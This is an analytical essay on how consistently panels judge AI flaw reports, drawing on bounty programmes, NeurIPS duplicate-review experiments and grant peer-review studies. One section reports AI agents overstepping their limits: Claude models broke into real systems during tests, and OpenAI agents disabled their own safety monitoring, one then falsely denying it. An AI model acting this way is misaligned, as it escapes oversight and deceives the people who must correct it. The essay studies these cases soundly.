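OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports when the forum essay appeared, with a recent average of $250, the minimum payment. The essay's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but also considers low awareness and an overly strict reading of the rules. Because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or rejects, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The author recommends publishing real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons. This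 would help submitters and let researchers give the same examples to another panel.

### When AI writes the reports

All of these programmes depend on someone having time to read submissions, and AI tools now make it very easy to write a convincing report. The clearest figures come from ordinary software security. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, relays numbers from a talk about Microsoft's reporting queue. Submissions had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month. The share with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and then fallen to 24%, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem didn't exist.

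At those rates, Microsoft's engineers spend at least 2,400 hours a month on reports that lead nowhere, which is full-time work for about 15 people. Submissions had improved since the peak, but their volume was still a heavy burden. Ellis, who helped to build the triage queues at the bounty platform Bugcrowd, notes that obvious junk takes little work to close, but plausible reports that turn out to be wrong take a lot.

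Those queues reflected a judgement that wrongly dismissing a report is worse than wrongly pursuing one. Ellis reasons that wrongly pursuing a report wastes an hour, while wrongly dismissing one can mean missing the bug and losing the goodwill of the person who found it. Giving every plausible report the benefit of the doubt made sense while there were few of them. Once a team no longer has time to pursue them all, though, each hour spent on a false report is taken from a genuine one. The team then has reason to become stricter, even if its view of what counts as a flaw hasn't changed.

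A team might also assign fewer people to each report. If each judge were 70% accurate, as in the earlier example, two single reviewers would disagree 42% of the time, compared with 27% for two five-member panels.

Some companies have restricted who can submit bug reports. Google froze its open-source bounty amid a flood of poor AI-generated reports (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). GitHub now runs separate public and private schemes after a similar surge (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Ellis accepts such limits as a temporary measure but thinks they fix the wrong part of the process, because a real vulnerability is a risk no matter who finds it.

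A common compromise is to filter people by their track record. McGregor and colleagues recommend this for flaw reports, and would have blocked the DEF CON submitters whose claims contradicted their data. Filtering would save time, but newcomers who find genuine flaws would have more trouble getting their reports considered.

Reports about AI behaviour may be even more vulnerable to this flood than reports about software. An engineer can often test a claimed software exploit by running it. For a behavioural flaw, a submitter can use one model to try thousands of prompts on another and write up the worst results. Even if all the examples are real, the panel still has to decide whether they amount to a flaw.

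### Developers judging their own models

Developers also rule on misbehaviour they discover themselves. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, is a voluntary scheme for investigating and disclosing such cases. "Misalignment" broadly means that a model acts against what its developers or users intend. Two verdicts from 2026 suggest that developers can reasonably apply the word in different ways.

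Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

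In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

In both sets of cases, an agent exceeded its proper limits while carrying out a task. Anthropic based its verdict on the warning signs the models had ignored, so it didn't need to find a bad motive, whereas OpenAI's word "benign" seems to concern motive. If motive were the test, the Claude models could also be called over-persistent. OpenAI's agents might count as misaligned under a test of recklessness, even if they had misread their instructions, provided they had ignored signs that they lacked permission. The false denial makes an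 innocent explanation harder to accept in that case, although a model can misreport its actions without meaning to deceive.

The two companies may not disagree as much as their wording suggests. They were judging different conduct, and OpenAI offered a possible explanation, not a final ruling. Anthropic also ruled against its own models, so developers don't always choose the most flattering reading. Testing whether the companies apply different standards would require each to judge the other's records without seeing the original verdict, preferably alongside assessors neither had chosen.

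## Peer-review experiments that judged the same work twice

Measuring how often two flaw panels disagree requires giving both the same reports, without telling either about the other, and comparing their verdicts. No AI vendor appears to have published such a test, but the organisers of a large machine-learning conference have twice run one on research papers. Their experiments cover the whole review process, from the first reading to the final decision, including the authors' replies and the chair's ruling, whereas most rating studies stop at individual scores.

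### The NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided their reviewers at random into two groups and sent about 10% of the submitted papers to both.

Their successors repeated the experiment in 2021, when NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers. As Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, they gave each duplicated paper two area chairs, who lead the discussion and recommend a decision, and twice the usual number of reviewers, then divided these people at random between the two copies. The reviewers did not know that a second copy existed. The authors learned of it just before the first reviews arrived and were instructed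 to answer each set separately.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Splits that chance would produce | 39% | 35% |
| Kappa | 0.330 | 0.345 |

The kappas follow from the counts. In 2021, the committees for the original copies accepted 206 papers and the committees for the duplicates accepted 195. Chance agreement was therefore

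$$p_e = \frac{206}{882}\times\frac{195}{882} + \frac{676}{882}\times\frac{687}{882} = 0.649$$

and chance alone would have split the committees on about 35% of papers. They actually agreed on 77.0%, so kappa is (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or 0.345. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe the result as a 35% improvement on chance, which is almost the same quantity as kappa. It is a coincidence that chance would also produce 35% disagreement.

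The margin of error is about ±0.17 for the 2014 kappa and ±0.08 for the 2021 one. These figures give no sign that growth made the conference's decisions more arbitrary, although many researchers believed it had.

The 2021 figure may be slightly too favourable. It counts 118 papers as rejected by both committees, but their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews, and each withdrawal removed both copies. Without those papers, the committees disagree on 26.6% of submissions and kappa falls to 0.31. Both committees would certainly have rejected some of the withdrawn papers, so the true level of agreement probably lies between the two estimates.

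Most of the public discussion after 2014 concerned the accepted papers. In both years, the other committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one committee accepted. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. Some of this difference arises because the committees rejected most papers, so it does not by itself show that reviewers recognise bad work better than good work. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would agree on 77% of each other's rejections and only 23% of each other's acceptances.

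Being more selective made the outcome more arbitrary. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that if the committees had also rejected the papers they marked as weak acceptances, the acceptance rate would have fallen from 23% to 16%, and the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected would have risen from 51% to 63%. One set of committees chose 29 papers for talks or special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, which gives a kappa of about 0.08. A flaw panel that reserves its largest awards for a few outstanding reports could be just as inconsistent in choosing them.

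### Why the committees split

Beygelzimer and colleagues later contacted the chairs of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions, showed them what the other committee had written, and asked for their views. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. The responses cover 99 of the 203 papers with different decisions, and chairs from both committees replied for only 18.

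When the chairs made each recommendation, they also noted whether it could move up or down a level. They did this before anyone knew where the decisions had split, so hindsight didn't affect which papers they considered borderline. Excluding the splits that a one-level move would have removed lowers the rate from 23% to 16%. By that measure, about 30% of the splits were borderline.

Many of the rest were more serious. Some chairs disagreed about how much a contribution was worth or how severe its limitations were. In other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close prior work that the other missed. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so even a unanimous verdict from a flaw panel wouldn't guarantee that a second panel would agree.

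The experiment's rules also produced a small test of something closer to judging flaws. If only one committee accepted a paper, the conference accepted it unless somebody had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. The conference rejected four papers on this ground after one committee had accepted them. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference accepted both papers on conditions that the two committees set together. Six cases are too few to give a rate of agreement, but they show that a committee can overlook a serious error, and that two committees that both know about an error can disagree about how much it matters.

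The figures on ethics are more worrying. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review over concerns such as bias, privacy or harmful uses. One set of committees flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three flagged papers in common. Raw agreement is 96% because both left most papers unflagged, but kappa is only 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag.

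Deciding whether research breaches an ethical expectation is similar to deciding whether an AI system's behaviour breaches an unwritten policy. But the reviewers had to notice the problem themselves, whereas the submitter of a flaw report points it out. The two committees would probably have agreed with each other more often if asked directly about each flagged paper.

### What reviewers share

Cortes and Lawrence also tried to separate the paper's contribution to a score from the reviewer's. They treated the score that reviewer $j$ gives to paper $i$ as a sum of three parts:

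$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of the judgement that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general generosity, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Their estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Generosity accounts for less than a tenth of the total, so correcting for strict and lenient reviewers would remove little of the scatter. The doctors who judged medical AI answers for HealthBench showed a similar pattern.

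After that correction, half of the remaining variation is personal opinion, and the other half is shared. This implies a correlation of about 0.50 between two single reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence note that this is close to the 0.55 they observed between the two committees' average scores, but by the Spearman–Brown formula, the averages of two groups of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.55 between averages implies only about 0.29 between single reviewers. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers of the same copy influenced one another, which the model would count as shared judgement. Personal opinion may therefore account for more than half of the remaining variation.

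The two chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, warn against treating consistency as the goal, since consistent committees can still choose badly. They argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better that they don't all make the same ones, because consistent mistakes can shut out a whole type of paper. Likewise, someone whose flaw report is rejected through bad luck can try another panel, but that won't help if every panel misjudges that kind of report.

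The researchers counted citations seven years later to see whether the reviewers had chosen well. Review scores had no detectable correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), and a weak but detectable one among the rejected papers that could be traced (0.22). Citations are a rough measure of quality, and a narrow range of scores among accepted papers would weaken any correlation, so this doesn't prove that the scores were uninformative. It does show that a panel's verdicts are hard to check when there is no agreed answer.

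### Estimates from public scores

Judging papers twice takes a lot of reviewers' time, and the 2021 experiment added about 10% to the conference's reviewing work. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used the published review scores of another large machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), to estimate how often a second committee would disagree. The data covered 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the papers rather than the reviewers, modelled how scores turn into decisions, and simulated two fresh committees for each paper. With the three or four reviewers ICLR used in each year, the simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers.

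Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, leaving out the withdrawn papers. With four reviewers on each committee, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the actual rate was 26.6%. The error is larger in terms of kappa, about 0.43 instead of 0.31. With three reviewers, the prediction was 24.0%, which is within sampling error of the actual rate. Huang suspects that the method wrongly counts agreement reached in discussion as a sign of quality. The method also leaves out randomness in the chairs' decisions, and adding some raised the four-reviewer prediction to 25.7%.

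Passing the test would also have shown little about the reviewers' skill, because a disagreement rate of about 25% is consistent with quite different levels of skill. When Huang assumed that reviewers were far noisier than the scores suggested, the predicted rate was 25.6%, still compatible with the NeurIPS result. Over the nine years, Huang found no robust trend in how often committees would disagree.

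A study published in November 2026 found a decline by looking at the scores reviewers gave before any discussion. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a model to first-round scores for the conferences of 2023 to 2027 and simulated each conference twice, accepting the top 32% of papers each time. A rerun returned 56% of the accepted list in 2023 but only 47% in 2027, where random selection would return 32%. If $t$ is the share of the list that returns and $a$ is the acceptance rate, then

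$$\kappa = \frac{t-a}{1-a}$$

which gives 0.36 for 2023 and 0.22 for 2027. The first value is close to the NeurIPS result, although a simulation of first-round scores leaves out everything that happens later.

Careless reviewing does not seem to explain the decline, because reviewers of the same paper continued to differ by about the same amount between 2023 and 2025. Over that period, fewer papers stood out and more were rated close to the acceptance threshold. By 2025, six in ten ratings were one of the two marginal scores, just above or just below the threshold. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether the papers had become more alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks.

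In the model, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell most sharply in 2027, by 5.4 percentage points. The number of reviewed papers more than doubled that year, to 40,458. ICLR had moved from six rating levels to four, and the average paper had about three reviews instead of nearly four. The coarser scale and smaller number of reviews accounted for 4.7 points of the drop. With three reviews on four levels, 21% of the simulated papers had an average score exactly at the acceptance cutoff, so the model chose among them at random.

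Vendors that receive large numbers of AI-written flaw reports could easily make the same changes. The ICLR results suggest that this would make verdicts less repeatable, even if each adjudicator were as careful as before.

### Choosing the better of two

Some studies measure how often two judges prefer the same item from a pair, where guessing would produce 50% agreement. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, a study of AI-generated hypotheses, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) also compared reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Independent reviewers preferred the same paper 61.0% of the time.

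That figure can be put on the scale of the earlier ones. If scores follow a bell curve and a single reviewer's reliability is $r$, two reviewers will prefer the same paper with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

An agreement rate of 61% implies a reliability of about 0.34. This figure is approximate because real scores are whole numbers and often tie, but it is close to the 0.29 implied by the 2014 committees' results.

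In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built the nearest equivalent in AI safety, a test of whether models can judge research proposals. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each of 135 AI-written proposals. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than guessing.

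The published test contains 92 pairs on which human agreement is an estimated 77%. Baig and colleagues reached this higher figure by keeping only pairs where one researcher, after discussing the proposals with a colleague, felt strongly confident and scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. To estimate agreement, they compared scores for the two proposals that could come from different people. Agreement was 83% on pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that condition.

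The 77% therefore applies to cases where at least one expert saw a clear difference, and would be a poor estimate of how often two safety experts agree about an ordinary pair.

The researchers' recorded discussions help to explain the disagreements. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the causes:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work | 23% |
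| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question behind it | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, missing knowledge and confusing text together make up about a third of the total, and better-prepared submissions might prevent some of that. A similar share of disagreement among flaw adjudicators could be avoidable, but they would still differ over what matters.

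### Grants and journal articles

In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon sent new reviewers 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already ruled on, half of them funded. They concluded that another equally qualified group would reverse perhaps 25% to 30% of the decisions. Random decisions would have reversed half, so kappa was roughly 0.4 to 0.5. That is higher than at NeurIPS, but kappa also tends to be higher when successes and failures are evenly balanced.

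Pier and colleagues (2018) reported a much bleaker result in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found essentially no agreement. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no closer than two scores for different applications. Erosheva and colleagues responded to this study by pointing out that the applications were all of high quality. It therefore shows that reviewers could not rank strong applications consistently, though they might still have been able to tell a strong application from a weak one.

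Most results fall between these two. The review *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* gives reliabilities of about 0.19 to 0.23 for a single reviewer in several settings. Averaging the ratings of several reviewers raises reliability, as theory predicts. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports intraclass correlations for average ratings of 0.18 to 0.37 in nine National Science Foundation programmes and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund.

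One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reports very high agreement among experts who assessed applications to a European Union research scheme, usually in groups of three. It suggests that the high quality of the applications may be part of the reason. If so, the result may show that most scores were close together rather than that reviewers could consistently pick out the best applications.

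Choosing different reviewers does not seem to be an easy way to reduce disagreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders to see whether factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another were related to agreement. Several factors were, but most of the effects were small. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that high-expertise and low-expertise pairs of reviewers agreed about equally often on whether to fund an application. Both kinds of pair agreed on 81% to 82% of weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the strongest.

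*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) provides the broadest evidence for journals. It combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17. This figure measures agreement between individual reviewers, so it isn't surprising that whole NeurIPS committees agreed more.

### Errors planted on purpose

All these studies measure agreement where the right answer isn't known. Other experiments create a right answer by planting errors in a manuscript, then count how many the reviewers find.

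Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent a journal's reviewers a paper describing an invented trial of a migraine treatment. The paper contained ten major errors. About 200 reviewers replied, and on average they found roughly a third of the major errors. About 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for the few who recommended acceptance.

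In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. Those who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, they found that neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring signed reviews helped reviewers find more of the weaknesses.

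These counts probably understate what reviewers saw, since someone who has found one fatal error has little reason to list the rest. Even so, they may help explain why committees with similar standards can reach opposite verdicts. If each reviewer has a 25% chance of finding a particular error, and reviewers miss things independently, a group of three will find it 58% of the time. With two such groups, there is a 49% chance that only one will find it, though that figure would probably be lower if reviewers tended to miss the same errors.

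A flaw panel has an easier task than a peer reviewer in one respect, because the submitter says where the alleged fault is. The panel still has to find weaknesses in the submitter's evidence, such as a misleading selection of outputs or a prompt in which the submitter asked for the bad behaviour. Peer reviewers often miss planted errors, so panels would probably often miss these weaknesses too, and most of those misses would lead them to accept reports wrongly. A panel that searched harder, perhaps because it wanted to reject the report, would find more real weaknesses but also more excuses to reject it.

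### How flaw panels differ from conferences

Conferences have a limited number of places, so their cutoff often falls among many papers of similar merit. A flaw panel can accept every report that shows a breach. If its standard leaves few borderline reports, panels should agree more often than conference committees do. They lose some of this advantage if the vendor has a fixed award budget or too few engineers, because they then have to ration acceptances as conferences do.

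Flaw panels can also rerun the model, while conference reviewers seldom repeat an experiment. Suppose this lets two panels reject the same half of all reports on the facts, but they judge the other half as inconsistently as the 2021 committees did, with a kappa of 0.345, and each accepts 45% of it. They would disagree on 32% of that half, or 16% of all reports, and overall kappa would rise to about 0.54. The panels would look much more reliable without being any better at judging the reports that the facts didn't settle. A report accepted by one panel would still have a 36% chance of rejection by the other, compared with 51% at NeurIPS.

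We should expect more agreement on narrower questions. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems that control robots respond to danger, two experts checked whether each response identified the source of risk, chose a suitable next action and included any necessary question or safety limit. Their kappas ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. The near-even balance of passes and failures helped raise these values, but no merit review comes close to them.

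Technical questions are not always easier to agree on than questions of merit, however. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on six qualities, including novelty and importance. Their scores correlated at 0.57 on average, and they agreed least about soundness, probably because nobody had carried out the research and they had to predict whether each idea would work. Similarly, a panel that can run a model can check how it behaves, but a panel asked how that behaviour would affect millions of users has to make a prediction.

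Other differences would make flaw panels less consistent. NeurIPS committees usually had at least three reviewers and a chair, and the reviewers used a common form that defined each score. A vendor may give a report to one busy employee, and two panels may share no written standard. Genuine flaws may also be much rarer than good papers. The NeurIPS results became more arbitrary as acceptance became rarer, so a panel that accepts one report in twenty could be less consistent in what it accepts than the conference was. A model can also change between two panels' tests, whereas both NeurIPS committees read the same paper.

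Beygelzimer and colleagues mention that reviewers could judge papers only on technical correctness, not importance, as they do at the journal *PLOS One*. Having two committees review the same papers under that rule would give a closer comparison with panels judging AI flaws, especially if the committees could rerun the papers' experiments.

Even that test would leave out one likely source of disagreement, a difference in strictness between the two panels. The NeurIPS organisers assigned reviewers to the two committees at random from the same pool, so neither committee had a systematic reason to be stricter, and in 2021 they accepted similar numbers of papers. Their disagreement is almost entirely noise. Vendor employees and outside experts come from different pools, and if one group is more willing to call a behaviour a flaw, that difference will add to the noise.

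## Whether discussion makes panels more reliable

The NeurIPS committees disagreed on almost a quarter of papers even though reviewers could discuss each paper before the decision. Discussion can increase agreement within a panel without increasing agreement between panels. Someone who submits a flaw report needs a verdict that a different panel would also have reached.

Suppose three adjudicators score the severity of flaw reports, and a single adjudicator's scores have a reliability of 0.27, as in the earlier example. The average scores of two such panels will correlate at about 0.53. If the members of each panel discuss the reports and all adopt their panel's average, they will agree perfectly with one another, but the correlation between the two panels will still be 0.53. If each panel instead adopts the scores of its most persuasive member, who is no better a judge than the others, its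 members will again agree perfectly, but the correlation between panels will fall to 0.27. Discussion raises the correlation above 0.53 only if it adds something that both panels would find, such as a fact about the model.

### Agreement within panels and between them

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, measured agreement both within and between panels. They recruited 42 scientists with experience of reviewing for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and formed four mock panels, which drew on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. Before each meeting, three assigned reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed roughly the better-scoring half, and everyone present gave a final score. For the applications that panels discussed, Krippendorff's alpha was as follows:

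| | Assigned reviewers, before | Assigned reviewers, after | Whole panel, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel (average of four) | −0.224 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | −0.012 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

Agreement within panels rose sharply, but some of the final agreement reflects an expectation that the other members would stay within the range the three reviewers announced. Between panels, alpha stayed close to zero. Pier and colleagues report a fall from 0.231 to −0.052, but their starting figure includes applications that panels never discussed. The alphas therefore show no gain from discussion, but they don't establish a clear loss.

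By another measure, discussion may have reduced agreement between panels. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the most and least favourable panels grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points after discussion, though this increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

One application, which the researchers called "Molloy", shows how this can happen. Its reviewers' scores initially averaged 3.0 in each of two panels. In one, all three reviewers had moved to 4 when the chair objected that "four is a very high score" (meaning a good one) for work with such serious problems, and they all changed to 5. In the other panel, the average stayed at 3.0.

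The panel that marked Molloy down became stricter in general. The published scores show that, on the ten applications it shared with at least one other panel, its reviewers averaged 2.6 before the meeting, compared with 2.7 in the other panels. Afterwards, the averages were 3.6 and 3.0. A panel can apparently develop a bias during a single meeting, even if its members arrive without one.

These were small mock panels with no money at stake. Every application had won funding, either at once or after revision, so their similar quality may have kept alpha low. But a Finnish experiment supports the same conclusion. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 applications for health research funding. According to Pier and colleagues, discussion did not make the reviewers' evaluations more reliable. *What do we know about grant peer review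 in the health sciences?* puts agreement between the two panels at 65% to 69%. If each panel had favoured half the applications, kappa would be only 0.30 to 0.38, and lower still if they had favoured fewer.

Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio (2007), in *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications*, studied fellowship committees in which two members scored each proposal using a detailed rating guide. These two then presented their reviews at a meeting and took questions, after which every member gave a score. Obrecht and colleagues concluded that the meeting made the process no fairer or more effective than using the earlier scores alone. They did not compare committees judging the same proposals, so their study can't show whether discussion would have brought two committees closer to agreement. Discussion may change few outcomes. *Grant reviewer perceptions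 of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

The largest test comes from the 882 papers that NeurIPS judged twice in 2021. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) describe a similar result in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. In an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000), pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between reviewers from different pairs.

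*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* appears to be an exception, as it found high agreement both before and after consensus meetings. But its reviewers had little disagreement to resolve, and no second group judged the same applications.

### How scores move

Reviewers tend to move their scores towards one another's. According to Huang's summary, Gao and colleagues (2019) found that a reviewer's final score at a large language-processing conference depended largely on the initial score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. Observational data can't separate the effect of social pressure from that of good arguments, but a randomised experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) also found that other people's opinions strongly influenced experts' evaluations.

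The apparent size of the shift depends on the measure. Huang reports that Kargaran and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement among ICLR reviewers fell by about 9% to 10% after authors replied to their reviews, mostly on high-quality papers. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 in 2025. These results are compatible because correlation also depends on how much scores differ between papers. Reviewers of the same paper moved only somewhat closer, but the differences between papers grew much larger as scores rose on papers that were later accepted. The records do not show whether the higher scores led to the acceptances or followed them.

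Whether scores rise or fall also varies. At ICLR in 2025, reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. They raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below a paper's other reviews, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least that far above. Grant panels seem to move the other way. In all four of Pier and colleagues' panels, the assigned reviewers' average score for the discussed applications got worse, going from about 2.7 to 3.2 overall on a scale where higher is worse.

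The two settings differ in ways that could explain the results, so it would be wrong to conclude that low scores have more influence in one and high scores in the other. ICLR authors can answer criticism, which gives a harsh reviewer a reason to relent. The grant applicants could not respond, and the panels discussed only applications that had scored well, some of them probably through lucky early scores that a closer look would correct. Harsh comments do tend to accompany rejection. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, found that ICLR accepted 19% of borderline papers whose reviews were mainly negative in tone and 35% of those whose reviews were mainly positive. But the papers with negative reviews may have been weaker.

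A flaw panel's procedure could therefore bias its verdict. Discussion may drift towards acceptance if submitters can reply to the panel and vendors can't, and towards rejection if only the vendor is present.

Scores can also converge while decisions get worse. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviews of the 2025 papers, then changed each score the way real reviewers had changed theirs from a similar starting position. The simulated reviewers learned nothing new about the papers. Agreement still rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. This probably happened because low scores moved up toward high ones much more often than high scores moved down, so a paper could gain a place just because its reviewers had disagreed. The simulation leaves out the benefit of real replies from authors, which can correct a reviewer's mistake.

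### Whether the first speaker sways the outcome

A panel's verdict might depend partly on who speaks first. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, using 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had received differing scores. For a random half, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. All the reviewers had already submitted written reviews.

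The request made the openers in the two groups different enough for a fair test. On a six-point scale, the reviewers who opened the discussion initially gave average scores of 4.03 in the positive group and 2.76 in the negative group. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the positive group and 25% in the negative group. This is the opposite of what herding would produce, but chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a disadvantage of 8 percentage points to an advantage of 1 percentage point for papers with a positive opener. In both groups, average scores barely changed, while the spread of scores on each paper shrank by about a fifth.

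Earlier research found that the first solution proposed in a group predicted its decision better than the members' initial opinions did. Stelmakh and colleagues note that the first speakers in some of those studies had chosen to go first, so they may have been people who would have dominated the discussion anyway.

The trial doesn't rule out other kinds of influence. *Peer Review of Grant Applications* describes committees that had little time for each proposal and usually accepted a reviewer's opinion when the reviewer presented it clearly. They tended to have a longer discussion when the reviewer was hesitant. A flaw panel that relies on one member to summarise each report could be influenced in the same way, whoever speaks first.

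### What discussion can add

Members can also share facts that only one of them noticed and correct one another's plain errors. A short conversation could probably have settled many of the disagreements in the *TASTE* study that came from misreading or missing knowledge.

The earlier example of three reviewers assumed that the group finds an error if any one of them does. When a panel judges a flaw report with a decisive weakness, that assumption holds only if the members discuss the report, someone who spotted the weakness points it out, and the others accept the point. If they vote without discussion, the panel rejects the report only if at least two members spotted the weakness.

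| Chance that one member spots it | Panel acts on it, no discussion | Panel acts on it, with discussion | Two panels differ, no discussion | Two panels differ, with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 58% | 26% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% | 22% |

When the weakness is hard to spot, discussion makes each panel far more accurate but makes two panels disagree more often, because panels that don't discuss usually both miss the weakness and so agree. When it is easier to spot, discussion improves both accuracy and agreement. The grant studies therefore show only that discussion didn't make decisions more repeatable, not that it failed to improve them.

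Expecting a meeting may also make panel members prepare better. In *Meetings that matter*, Oxley (2025) argues from an exploratory analysis of grant panels that members review applications more systematically when they know they will have to discuss them, because their reputation is at stake. If so, a vendor that cancelled its panel's meetings might also get worse individual verdicts.

### Verdicts first, discussion second

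A flaw panel could keep the exchange of facts and limit the pressure to conform by working in this order:

1. Each member reads the report alone and writes an answer, with reasons, to each of the four questions that make up a flaw verdict.
2. The members compare verdicts and discuss the reports on which they differ, rerunning the model to settle factual disputes.
3. Each member votes again in private and notes what, if anything, changed their mind.
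4. The panel keeps both sets of verdicts.

Conferences and grant agencies already collect independent reviews before discussion. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that reviewers who have committed to an opinion may be harder to sway, which could explain why it made no detectable difference who spoke first. Their trial didn't test this explanation, because it had no group that talked before writing reviews.

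Bertens, van Mourik and colleagues (2015), in *Staged decision making was an attractive alternative to a plenary approach*, come closest to testing the first two steps together. They compared three ways for a medical panel to diagnose patients. When the panel discussed every patient, it diagnosed heart failure in 46%. Applying a fixed rule to the members' separate diagnoses gave 28%, and the result differed from full discussion for 28 patients. In the staged method, members diagnosed separately and then discussed only the patients they disagreed about. This gave 43%, and eight diagnoses differed from full discussion. For chronic lung disease, the staged method and full discussion gave the same diagnoses. The staged method nearly reproduced the results of full discussion in less time, but the comparison doesn't show that either method was accurate or that a second panel would have agreed.

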